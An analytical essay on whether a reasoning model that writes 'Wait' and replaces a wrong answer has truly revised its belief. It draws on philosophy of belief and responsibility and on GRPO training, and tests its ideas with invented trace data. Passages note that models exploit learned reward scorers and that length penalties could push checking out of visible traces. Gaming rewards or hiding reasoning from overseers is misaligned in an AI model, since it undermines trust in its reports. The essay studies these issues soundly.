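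Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. The 42 is wrong, but one error doesn't rule out a belief, because accuracy applies to a whole set of sentences. A probe that tracked the model's view of hundreds of easy sums could still show that the model had this one wrong.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the state marks "42 are left" as true, it should also mark "fewer than 43 are left" as true and "44 are left" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Existing probes have failed this test. Levinstein and Herrmann took a probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts and tested it on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated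 with truth in the original sentences.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about pens. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this partly on practical grounds, since we could never use a probe to learn what a model believed about a new topic if each topic required fresh training. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the direction that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

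The most important criterion for revision is use, which means that the model relies on the state to determine what it writes. If researchers alter the activations so that "7 × 8 = 54" reads as false, the model should become less likely to subtract 12 from 54.

All four criteria concern beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also change sensibly from one moment to the next. They say it may be reasonable to expect this within a single run, but note that such constraints are controversial even for people. Their criteria could help establish that a model believed the answer was 42 and later believed it was 44, but they don't cover how the two beliefs must be connected.

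### When the sentence, the forced answer and the probe disagree

The written sentence, the forced answer and the state a probe reads could each be the model's belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for interpreting both a system's mechanisms and its behaviour in terms of attitudes such as belief and subjective probability, so he would draw on more than one of these sources. They can conflict. The table gives invented readings taken just after the model writes "42 are left".

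| Written | Forced answer | Probe | Most plausible description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 42 | The model holds 42, so a later 44 could be a change of view. |
| 42 | 44 | 44 | The model already favours 44, and "Wait" brings the text into line with it. |
| 42 | 42 | 44 | The activations carry the right answer, but the model does not use it. |
| 42 | sometimes 42, sometimes 44 | unclear | The model has low confidence, or no view yet. |

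In the second row, the model may still have changed its view, but before it wrote "Wait". It would then be using the word to report that earlier change or to cover up a slip in the writing. In the third row, the probe's reading fails the use criterion, so the model has no hidden belief in 44.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text already contains "42 are left" at that point and a model that must answer at once may simply copy it. A forced answer from just before the model writes 42 is more informative, as are follow-up questions whose answers do not appear in the text. How often these measures disagree in real traces is an empirical question, and later sections cover the measured guesses and the probe readings. But when the other measures agree with each other and contradict the written sentence, the sentence is the weakest evidence of what the model believes,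 because people and models can both write things that the rest of their behaviour contradicts.

### What withdrawing 54 requires

Logicians have a formal account of giving up a belief. The dominant version, known as AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows from it. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes a sentence p, along with enough others that p no longer follows. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences. The Levi identity, after Isaac Levi, defines revision by combining them:

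K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by p, you first remove enough that your beliefs no longer imply that p is false, and then you add p. Suppose the model in the pens example starts with these beliefs:

- 7 × 8 = 54;
- 7 × 8 is not both 54 and 56;
- if 7 × 8 = 54, then 42 pens are left;
- if 7 × 8 = 56, then 44 pens are left.

It then works out that 7 × 8 = 56. The first two sentences together imply that this is false, so one of them has to go. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs that are least useful in inquiry, which here means dropping 54 and keeping the general point that a product has only one value. The three remaining sentences no longer imply that 42 pens are left. Adding 56 gives 44. (For this to work, the logic has to treat the sums as ordinary statements. If it included the whole of arithmetic, believing 54 would be a contradiction, and in AGM a contradictory set of beliefs contains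 every sentence there is.)

The example assumes that 42 is held only because of 54. Standard AGM treats 42 as a belief in its own right, because K includes all its consequences, and the basic rules allow a contraction that drops 54 but keeps 42. Later logicians addressed this by using belief bases, which list only what someone believes independently. A derived belief is then dropped when it loses its support in the base.

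The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob, who both think the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs. Bob believes that the party will back the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party backs it. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

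A model that withdraws 54 must also withdraw 42 unless, like Abe, it has a separate reason for 42. The reverse inference is less safe, because a model that changes its answer to 44 may have redone the whole sum.

### Withdrawing a line that stays on the page

A model cannot delete what it has written, so its text can only expand. If every line in the trace counted as a belief, the model would end up believing both 54 and 56. Belief bases can represent this because a base can contain a contradiction without containing every sentence. They also allow revision in either order. Internal revision removes the old belief before adding the new one, with a stage in between where the person has no view, while external revision adds the new belief first, so the person holds both for a time. The pens trace looks external because 56 appears while 54 is still there, although the activations could have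 gone through the steps in the other order.

A model has therefore withdrawn 54 if its later steps no longer rely on it, just as scientists who keep a lab notebook in ink leave a wrong measurement on the page but stop using it. If asked after the correction how many pens the shop had at the start, and how many packs of four they would have filled, a model that has withdrawn 54 should answer 56 and 14. Withdrawal comes in degrees, because the old digits could still bias a later step towards them.

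The logic also covers cases in which a new idea is considered and rejected. In semi-revision, a person adds a new sentence to their beliefs and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or something older. A trace that reads "Wait, is it 54? No, 56 was right" fits this pattern, because the model considers 54, rejects it and keeps 56 as its answer.

### Whose belief it would be

The discussion so far has attributed the belief to the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) instead describes a language model as a simulator that can play endless characters but has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions". A character it plays can appear to have beliefs, as a character in a play does. On this view, the pens trace portrays a student who makes a mistake and catches it.

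Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. It never settled on one object, and a range of them remained possible at each point. Researchers can test the pens example the same way, by restarting the trace many times from just before the first product. If the totals come out as 42, 44 and 46, the model had not settled on 42 before writing it.

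But Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could easily get round this by recording its object in a hidden monologue. A reasoning trace is much like such a monologue. Once "54" is written in the trace, it constrains what comes next, whatever the model's state was beforehand. Their paper focuses on models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what that training adds.

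Herrmann and Levinstein have a more basic objection to this kind of scepticism. They argue that a system trained to predict text may still track the truth because doing so helps it predict well, just as people track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproduction. For example, nobody can convincingly play someone who is good at multiplication without getting the products right. In the later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan remains wary of attributing beliefs to simple chatbots but finds it more legitimate for enhanced ones, and allows that in some narrow settings role play differs little from the real thing.

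Chalmers leaves open whether the beliefs are real. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, whether or not it has genuine beliefs. In the abstract for his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the holder of these quasi-beliefs is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this largely sidesteps the interesting problem because it concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out conscious experience. For the pens trace, a more pressing worry is that quasi-beliefs may be too easy to attribute. If the printed words were enough, every "Wait" followed by a new number would be a quasi-change of mind, and the term could not distinguish revisions made for reasons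 from those made out of habit. Chalmers can answer that the interpretation must also fit what the system would do in other circumstances, but then whether a quasi-belief has changed depends mostly on that other behaviour.

Goldstein and Levinstein take real belief more seriously and consider instability the greatest threat to it, since a small change in the prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each session might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that one stable agent might sometimes say things it doesn't believe. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they add that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on it. Treating each session as a separate agent solves the problem between sessions but not within one. If the same trace, restarted at the same point,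 gives 42 on one run and 44 on the next, it seems excessive to count each run as a new agent.

Perhaps no one holds the belief. Jonathan Birch holds that no persisting entity corresponds to an AI companion's character, partly because several models or machines may share the processing of a single conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with Frodo Baggins. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further in one respect and treats a chatbot's sentences as meaningful only within a game of make-believe. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch and argue that characters with minds are plausible. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs to these systems gives some reason to accept the ascriptions, though other evidence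 could defeat it. It limits this claim to mental states that don't require consciousness, and it counts belief as one of them.

A change of mind requires the same holder to have had both answers. A trace could work like a scene with two characters, in which a careless student writes 42 and "Wait" brings in a teacher who writes 44. The text would contain a correction, but neither character would have changed their mind. Chalmers avoids this problem by tying beliefs to a single conversation, so that both answers belong to one holder. On the role-play view, a trace could still have two characters, because the word "Wait" can change which character the model is most likely to be playing.

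## What it takes to revise for a reason, and how to test for it

Even if a single model held both answers, first 42 and then 44, it may have had no reason for the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour doing something, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually does it. The fact that 7 × 8 is 56 is a normative reason to give up 42, whatever goes on inside the model. It is harder to tell whether the wrong product had anything to do with the change. Philosophers who work on free will have studied a very similar problem, and much of their work also applies to arithmetic.

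### Degrees of responsiveness

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people control an action closely enough to be morally responsible for it only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. They call this process a mechanism, by which Fischer means little more than the "way" the action comes about (Fischer 2010, *Precis of My Way*). To test a mechanism, you keep it the same, imagine different reasons, and ask what the person would then do.

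Responding to reasons takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity is the ability to act on the ones you recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing when she hears that her mother has been badly hurt. She says she really ought to stop and help, but carries on dancing. A trace that read "7 × 8 is 56, not 54, so 42 are left" would have the same fault, because it states the correction but keeps the answer based on 54.

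A mechanism is strongly responsive if it would produce a different action whenever there was sufficient reason for one, and weakly responsive if it would do so in at least one possible situation. A strongly responsive model would catch every slip, while a weakly responsive one need only catch at least one possible slip. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book that later went online, reject both as standards for responsibility. The strong standard would excuse anyone who knowingly does wrong, since such people fail to act on a reason they recognise. The weak standard would hold people responsible even if their responses to reasons made no sense. Suppose Matilda would stop waltzing for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum. She responds to one reason, but nobody would say she understands the value of money.

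*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) makes the same point with the example of Eric, who counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but doesn't count $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. Similarly, a model might reject 54 as the answer to 7 × 8 but accept 58 and 63. It may have learned "56, not 54" as a stock phrase.

Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense to an observer who knows their values and beliefs, but need only react to one sufficient reason in one possible situation. Some philosophers find the second requirement too easy to meet. Alfred Mele raised an objection of this kind to the 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes it up. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring a reaction in more than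 one such situation. Fischer and Ravizza defend the requirement by arguing that a single reaction shows a general capacity to react. They discuss Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would resist it only if a strong reason gave him much more energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be at work. McKenna replies that it could just as well be the same mechanism, which responds only to strong reasons.

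McKenna's worry is more persuasive for language models. A model that catches the error in "7 × 8 = 560" may well miss the one in "7 × 8 = 54", so one catch is poor evidence of a general capacity. The lenient standard for reactivity also lets us blame people who see that they are doing wrong and do it anyway. We aren't trying to blame the model for keeping 42, so we have no reason to set a lower standard for its reactions to reasons than for its recognition of them.

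Responsiveness also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson compare two friends who broke a promise to collect you from the airport. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Marcia was depressed and couldn't get off the couch, though she would have left her apartment for a million dollars or to escape a fire. On their account, a person is less reactive the more circumstances would have to change before they acted on a sufficient reason. Marcia is less reactive than Thomas, and so less blameworthy. Researchers could grade a model similarly by making the wrong product gradually less absurd, from 560 down to 54, and noting where the model stops rejecting it.

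Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own. Someone whose brain a scientist secretly stimulates might respond to reasons very well without being responsible for the result. This requirement matters for blame, but it can be set aside here because a revision can depend on an error no matter who installed the process that produced it.

### Following the process that actually ran

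Asking what the model would have written if the first line had said 56 is roughly the right test, but it can give the wrong answer when applied to the model as a whole.

The difficulty comes from a thought experiment in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969). Black wants Jones to do something but would prefer not to reveal this. He watches Jones for signs of the decision, such as a twitch that always precedes one of the two choices. If Jones is about to choose the wrong way, Black will make him choose the other way, for example by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt holds him just as responsible as if Black had never been there, because Black's readiness to intervene had no influence on what happened.

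The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version that bears more directly on responsiveness. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo for reasons of his own. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to switch to guitar, he would normally be glad to. But a demon named Jerry Garcia wants banjo music and would force Zappa to carry on. The demon never acts, yet by a simple counterfactual test Zappa isn't responding to reasons, because he would still have played the banjo if Hendrix had asked. Fischer solves this by removing the demon from the imagined situation and keeping the process in Zappa that actually produced the playing, which would have responded to Hendrix.

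A trace could have a demon too, in the form of a program that inserts "Wait" and a second attempt whenever the model is about to finish without one. In the pens trace, the model finds that 54 is wrong and writes "Wait" by itself, so the program does nothing. If the model had written 56 on the first line, the program would have inserted "Wait" anyway. A researcher who compared the two outputs would wrongly conclude that the error made no difference in the original trace. The researcher should switch the program off before running the comparison.

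The opposite mistake is probably more common in practice. If you ask a model directly whether 7 × 8 is 54, it will very likely answer no. This shows that the model as a whole can recognise the error, but the direct question may set off a process that had no part in the pens trace, so the "Wait" in that trace could still have been rote.

All this assumes that we can tell when two runs use the same process. Critics complain that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to do this for people and rely on intuitions about examples. Ishtiyaque Haji tries to do better by holding fixed the desire that leads to the action and the values behind it. With a language model, researchers can hold far more fixed, including the weights, the question, the sampling settings and every token before the edit. But replacing 54 with 58 changes the activations from that point on, and the new number might trigger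 a different process in the same weights. This is less likely if the model responds in a regular way across many such edits, but it is still possible.

Edited copies test what would have happened, but if Jones is responsible because of what actually happened, it is unclear why that should matter. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers with David Lewis's account of causal explanation, on which you explain an event by giving information about its causal history. Saying that a process responds to reasons gives this kind of information. Carolina Sartorio prefers to do without mechanisms and treats absences as causes, so Hendrix's not asking helped cause Zappa to play the banjo. On either approach, an edited copy of the pens trace is evidence about what caused the original revision, though it can mislead in a single case.

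### How an error can cause a revision in the wrong way

Even if the error caused the revision, it may not have been the model's reason for revising. In Donald Davidson's classic example about action, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would have explained it if he had let go on purpose, but he didn't.

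Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson responded that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way". Keil reports in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that Davidson thought any attempt to specify the right way was hopeless and even harmful. Keil sees a valuable insight in this defeatism. If so, no test of a model's revisions will define revising for a reason, and the best we can do is rule out the wrong ways one by one.

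Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, discusses two examples in which one thought leads to another without inference. In the first, which comes from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline and believes that he sees her. This makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he didn't infer the stain from Aline's presence. The other example shows that inference can be absent even when the causal route is direct. Whenever a habitual depressive thinks that he is having so much fun, this leads him straight to the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

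Both examples have counterparts in a trace. As with the coffee, a wrong product might lead the model to write a few extra words, which take it past the length at which it habitually writes "Wait". Or "7 × 8 = 54" might be rare in the training text, and rare strings might make "Wait" more likely, much as fun makes the depressive gloomy. In either case the model would not have written "Wait" after the correct product, 56, so simply comparing what it writes after 54 and after 56 would show that the error made a difference.

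The second of these could still start a proper correction. People often check a sum because something about it looks odd, before they know what. On Cariani's account, a trigger for reconsideration can be this crude. But once the model has started checking, a general signal that something is wrong is no longer enough, and the new answer should depend on what the check finds.

### Taking one thing to support another

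Boghossian thinks the depressive lacks a view about how his two thoughts are connected. He proposes the taking condition, which says that people infer something only if they take their premises to support it and come to believe it for that reason. He counts giving up old beliefs as inference, as well as adding new ones. A model that met the condition would give up 42 because it took the fact that 7 × 8 is 56 to count against it.

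He admits that this doesn't rule out deviant chains, since the taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way. He also rejects an easy way to satisfy the condition, which counts a consideration as your reason if you would cite it when asked. A reason must have had an effect at the time, and nothing people would say afterwards can make that true, though what they say may be very good evidence. If a model says it changed its answer because 54 was wrong, that explanation needs checking against what the model does.

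The taking condition threatens to start a regress. If taking is a belief, such as "if the shop had 56 pens and gave away 12, then 44 are left", and this belief is just another premise, then the thinker needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on forever. Lewis Carroll set out this problem in 1895. Boghossian considers whether the thinker might instead follow a rule, but following a rule such as "answer every email at once" already requires an inference, because you have to see that an email has arrived and conclude that you should answer it. He also doesn't want to explain rule-following by automatic processes outside awareness. They may explain quick, effortless thinking, but he is interested in reasoning in which people can become aware of why they move from one belief to another.

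Wright (2012) and McHugh and Way (2016) both reject the condition. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way argue that children and perhaps animals can reason without having the concept of support. They distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion, which means representing them that way, from treating them as support, which means using them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did support it. They accept that inference involves treating, and that it would be irrational to draw a conclusion while judging that your premises don't support it. But they don't think it follows that everyone who reasons has a thought about support.

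Others keep the condition but weaken it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* that a mind's steps involve implicit taking if rules built into its architecture guide them. Boghossian himself has since allowed that quick inferences, such as concluding from last night's rain that the streets are wet, seem to involve no taking state, but adds that an adult could form one.

It would be very hard to show that a language model meets the full condition, which is about a thinker with an aim. A trace can contain the words "54 is wrong, so 42 must be wrong too", which look like taking written down, but a model could produce those words without their having any effect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version is more promising, but a model learns most of what it does in training, and it is debatable whether learned weights count as built-in architecture. Treating is the easiest of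 the three to test. If the model treats 56 as counting against 42, what it writes next should depend on the 56.

### A four-part test

These ideas suggest four things to measure when a model revises an answer. Each is a matter of degree, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Detection is whether the model revises more often when there is something to correct:

detection = P(revise | error) − P(revise | no error)

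The score is the share of faulty traces in which the model replaces its answer, minus the share of sound traces in which it does. It is about 0 for a model that revises by rote and 1 for a model that replaces its answer in every faulty trace and no sound one.

Content concerns whether the revision depends on which error the trace contains. The simplest measure is how often the model names the actual mistake. To guard against stock phrases, researchers can replace 54 with 58, so that the trace reads "7 × 8 = 58, so 46 are left". A model that has found the mistake should now object to 58. Researchers can also move the mistake to the subtraction, as in "7 × 8 = 56, so 42 are left", where the product is right and the intermediate answer is the same as before. A model that responds with "7 × 8 is 56, not 54" is correcting an error that isn't there.

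Relevance is whether the model keeps its answer when a slip doesn't affect it. Suppose the trace has the shop selling 12 pens when it actually gave them away. The model would be right to point this out, but the number of pens left is the same. If the model changes its answer after such a slip, that suggests anything odd in the text can trigger a revision.

Route concerns whether the new answer comes from the correction that the model writes. One way to test this is to alter the correction. When the model writes "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56", researchers change 56 to 57 and let it continue. If the answer comes from the written correction, the model should now say that 45 pens are left. If it says 44 without remarking on the 57, it got the answer some other way. Deleting the correction is a less reliable test because, as in Frankfurt's example, the deletion might trigger a backup process. That process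 could reach 44 by itself, making it seem that the original correction had no effect when it did.

Here is how the test might turn out for two imaginary models. Researchers give each model 100 faulty traces that contain 7 × 8 = 54, and 100 sound traces. They then repeat the faulty traces with 58 in place of 54. For simplicity, each model revises 60 of the faulty traces in both rounds.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
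|---|---|---|
| Revises, out of 100 faulty traces | 60 | 60 |
| Revises, out of 100 sound traces | 45 | 5 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Revisions that name 54 as the mistake | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Revisions that name 58, once it replaces 54 | 4 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Revises, out of 100 traces with a harmless slip | 46 | 6 |
| Moves to 45 when the correction says 57 | 3 of 12 | 41 of 48 |

B is better than A at catching mistakes, but the two models look equally good if we consider only the faulty traces and ignore the sound ones. If an error never stops a model from making a revision it would have made anyway, about 45 of A's 60 revisions would have happened without the error, and only about 15 are due to it. About 55 of B's revisions are due to the error. With samples of this size, A's detection score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.29, so A might barely respond to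 the error at all. B's interval is about 0.44 to 0.66.

The difference matters more when mistakes are rare. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 traces are faulty. A will revise 60 of the faulty traces and 405 of the 900 sound ones, so 13% of its revisions are to faulty traces. B will revise 60 faulty traces and 45 sound ones, which raises the share to 57%. Because the sum has only one right answer, each revision of a sound trace replaces a right answer with a wrong one, at least until the model changes it again.

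A names the mistake in 12 of its revisions, which is close to the estimate that 15 are due to the error. So most of A's revisions could come from a rote habit and a few from a real check. But when 58 replaces 54, A names the actual mistake only 4 times. If it still writes "not 54" in several of the other revisions, some of the original 12 were recitation. B's count hardly changes. These counts can be too high or too low, since a model may name a mistake by luck or find one without mentioning it.

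Suppose instead that B had named the mistake in only 9 of its 60 revisions, with its detection score still at 0.55. B would then be good at detecting that something was wrong, but there would be little evidence that it had identified what. A general error signal could produce this result, and so could a habit of working every sum twice.

The harmless slip raises each model's number of revisions by one, which could easily be due to chance. Model A passes the relevance part of the test only because it revises at nearly the same rate whatever the trace contains, so a good relevance result means little unless detection is also good. On the route part, model B usually follows its own correction even when someone has tampered with it, while model A usually doesn't, although 12 cases are too few to be sure.

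### Solving again and correcting

None of these measures uses the final answer on its own, even though a model's change from 42 to 44 may look like a corrected mistake.

It may simply have solved the problem again. A model that forgets its first attempt and starts from the question will get 44 if it multiplies and subtracts correctly. It will get 44 if the first attempt said 54, if it said 58, and if the slip was in the subtraction. A model that finds the slip and repairs it also gets 44 every time. In the terms of Bayes' rule,

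P(44 | solved again) ≈ P(44 | corrected)

so the right answer leaves the odds between the two explanations where they were. It is good evidence that the model can do the sum, and no evidence of content sensitivity, which is the degree to which a revision depends on which error was made.

A high detection score doesn't show that a model revised its answer because it identified what was wrong with the first one. A model that always works a sum twice, gets it right the second time, and gives the second result would replace every wrong answer and keep every right one. It would score a perfect 1 on detection without needing to know where the first attempt went wrong.

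A trace with two errors can distinguish a model that corrects its work from one that starts again. Suppose the question says the shop gave away 12, but the first attempt reads "7 × 8 = 54, and the shop gave away 13, so 41 are left." A model that corrects only the product will subtract 13 from 56 and get 43, while one that starts again from the question will get 44. A very careful model that corrects both errors would also get 44, but it should mention both. The wrong answer, 43, is therefore better evidence of correction than the right one.

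Solving a problem again and correcting the first attempt can overlap. People often find a mistake by redoing a sum, getting a different result and comparing the two attempts line by line. The distinction depends on whether the model makes that comparison or only writes down the second result.

Reopening a question is different from changing the answer, and a careful model might reopen it nearly every time. Model B could write "Wait" in 90 of every 100 traces, whether faulty or sound, and then change its answer in 60 of every 100 faulty traces and 5 of every 100 sound ones. Researchers who counted the "waits" would find no sensitivity to error, while those who counted changed answers would find a detection score of 0.55. Bratman's point about habits of reconsideration applies here, because a habit can explain why B rechecked its answers but not why it changed them more often in faulty traces.

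Philosophers would apply the phrase "changing one's mind" to these cases in different ways. For Bratman and Holton, a model changes its mind when it has settled a question, reopens it, and comes to a different answer. It can do this by solving the problem again, without finding the slip. Friedman's account of double-checking also fits a fresh calculation, if the model is really inquiring. None of them would count reopening the question and arriving at 42 again as a change of mind.

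Boghossian also requires the model to give up 42 because it takes something to count against that answer. A second result of 44 can count against 42, since a sum has only one answer. So a model that solves the problem again may change its mind for a reason, but the reason is the new result and has nothing to do with 54. If the model just writes 44 after 42 without treating the two as conflicting, it has not reasoned from one to the other. McHugh and Way would describe the case in much the same way, but without requiring the model to have a thought about what supports what.

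On Fischer and Ravizza's kind of theory, whether a model revises for a reason depends on which reason we mean. A model that solves the sum again and reliably gets it right responds to the fact that its answer, 42, is wrong, because it would have kept a right answer. But it doesn't respond to the fact that the product, 54, is wrong, because it would have written the same words after any other slip. A model that corrects the product responds to both facts. The logic of belief revision also requires a model that accepts 56 to stop relying on 54.

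Everyday usage is closest to the more generous views. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets a lower total the second time has changed their mind about what they owe, even if they never discover where they went wrong. But it would be false to say they changed their mind because they noticed the waiter had charged them twice for the wine.

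## What training rewards when it rewards "wait, actually"

One diner adds up a restaurant bill a second time, and another notices that the waiter charged twice for the wine. Both pay the right amount. An outcome reward would treat them alike because it depends only on the total. To see how this affects a model's revisions, we can trace the reward from the final answer back to the individual words.

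### From the final answer to the word "wait"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, 16 of them in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, r. The algorithm then works out how well each attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

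Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely in the context where they appeared and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much any one update can change the model, and usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

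Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pens problem and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The right attempts might include these three:

- "7 × 8 = 54, so 42 are left. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so 44 are left."
- "7 × 8 = 56, so 44 are left. Wait, let me check. Yes, 44."
- "7 × 8 = 56, so 44 are left."

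"Wait" receives the same advantage, 0.58, in the first attempt, where it comes before a correction, and in the second, where it changes nothing. The wrong product, 54, also receives 0.58. PPO, an older algorithm, instead estimates a separate advantage for each token, as *FIPO* (2026) explains.

These mistakes in credit partly cancel out over many attempts. If "Wait" appears in four of the eight attempts, three right and one wrong, its advantages add up to zero. If all four are right, they add up to 2.3. Training thus makes the word more likely when it is more common in right attempts than in wrong ones at the same question. Liu and colleagues derive the underlying rule that the average push on a token depends on the reward that follows it, minus a baseline that doesn't affect the average. So, leaving aside some distortions in GRPO, "Wait" becomes more likely in a given context if writing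 it there leads to a right answer more often than the alternatives do.

GRPO thus tests whether "Wait" helps, but not how. The model also uses the same weights in every context, so an update that makes "Wait" more likely after 54 may also make it more likely after 56. And if a model gets all eight attempts right, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so easy sums don't discourage pointless "waits".

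A more detailed reward could in principle help. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of the working. But DeepSeek avoided such learned scorers for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

### When a blanket habit pays

Suppose a model reopens every answer it gives, whether or not anything is wrong. This sometimes fixes a wrong answer and sometimes breaks a right one. The habit raises the model's average reward if

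P(wrong) × P(fix) > P(right) × P(break)

P(wrong) and P(right) are the shares of first answers that are wrong and right, P(fix) is the chance that reopening a wrong answer corrects it, and P(break) is the chance that reopening a right answer makes it wrong. If 30% of first answers are wrong, and reopening fixes 40% of those but breaks 5% of the right ones, then reopening every answer gains 12 percentage points of accuracy (0.30 × 0.40) and loses 3.5 (0.70 × 0.05), for a net gain of 8.5. Training would therefore encourage the habit, even though 70% of the reopened answers were already right.

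A model that reopened only its wrong answers would gain the full 12 points, 3.5 more than a model that reopens right and wrong answers alike and breaks some of the right ones. So an outcome reward can sustain indiscriminate reopening, even though selective reopening earns more. The difference shrinks as second looks spoil fewer right answers. If they spoiled none, both models would earn the same reward, and training would not favor the selective one.

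The habit also helps less as the model improves. At these rates of fixing and breaking answers, it lowers accuracy once fewer than about 11% of first answers are wrong, with a loss of half a point at 10%. A model could therefore pick up a blanket habit early in training, when it makes many mistakes, and further training could then push it to drop the habit or become more selective.

A length penalty, which subtracts some reward for each extra token, strengthens that pressure. In the table, the penalty for reopening an answer is in the same units as accuracy, so a penalty of 5 means that each reopening subtracts 5% of the reward for a right answer.

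| Policy | Gain with no length penalty | Gain if reopening costs 5 | Gain if reopening costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reopens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reopens every answer | 8.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Reopens only wrong answers | 12 | 10.5 | 9 |

Reopening every answer stops raising the expected reward once the penalty for reopening passes 8.5. Reopening only wrong answers raises it until the penalty reaches 40, because the model is penalized only when it has a 40% chance of fixing the answer. The table overstates the advantage of being selective, though, since a model usually has to do some checking to find out which answers are wrong, and any checking it does in words is penalized too. A length penalty could therefore encourage a model to check its work without writing the check down, which would make its traces shorter and less informative.

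GRPO has a length effect of its own, and for wrong answers it works in the opposite direction. The original version divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length in tokens. In the pens example, a wrong attempt of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.017 per token, while a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.0017. A "Wait" in the longer attempt is therefore discouraged a tenth as much as one in the shorter attempt. Among right attempts, shorter ones get more encouragement per token.

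Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B both ways. The corrected algorithm preserved accuracy but made wrong answers much shorter. They found the same length bias in five popular open-source implementations of PPO. Some of the growth in response length during training may therefore come from how the algorithm averages, though people often take it as a sign that a model is learning to reflect.

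### What models can do before reinforcement learning

Training can reward self-correction only if the model already sometimes writes it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a study by the company Essential AI, looked for self-correction during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The researchers tested 40 saved copies of the open OLMo-2 models from different points in that stage. They gave each copy worked solutions that contained deliberate mistakes, added "Wait," at the end, and let the model continue. One early copy wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and changed its answer to 8.

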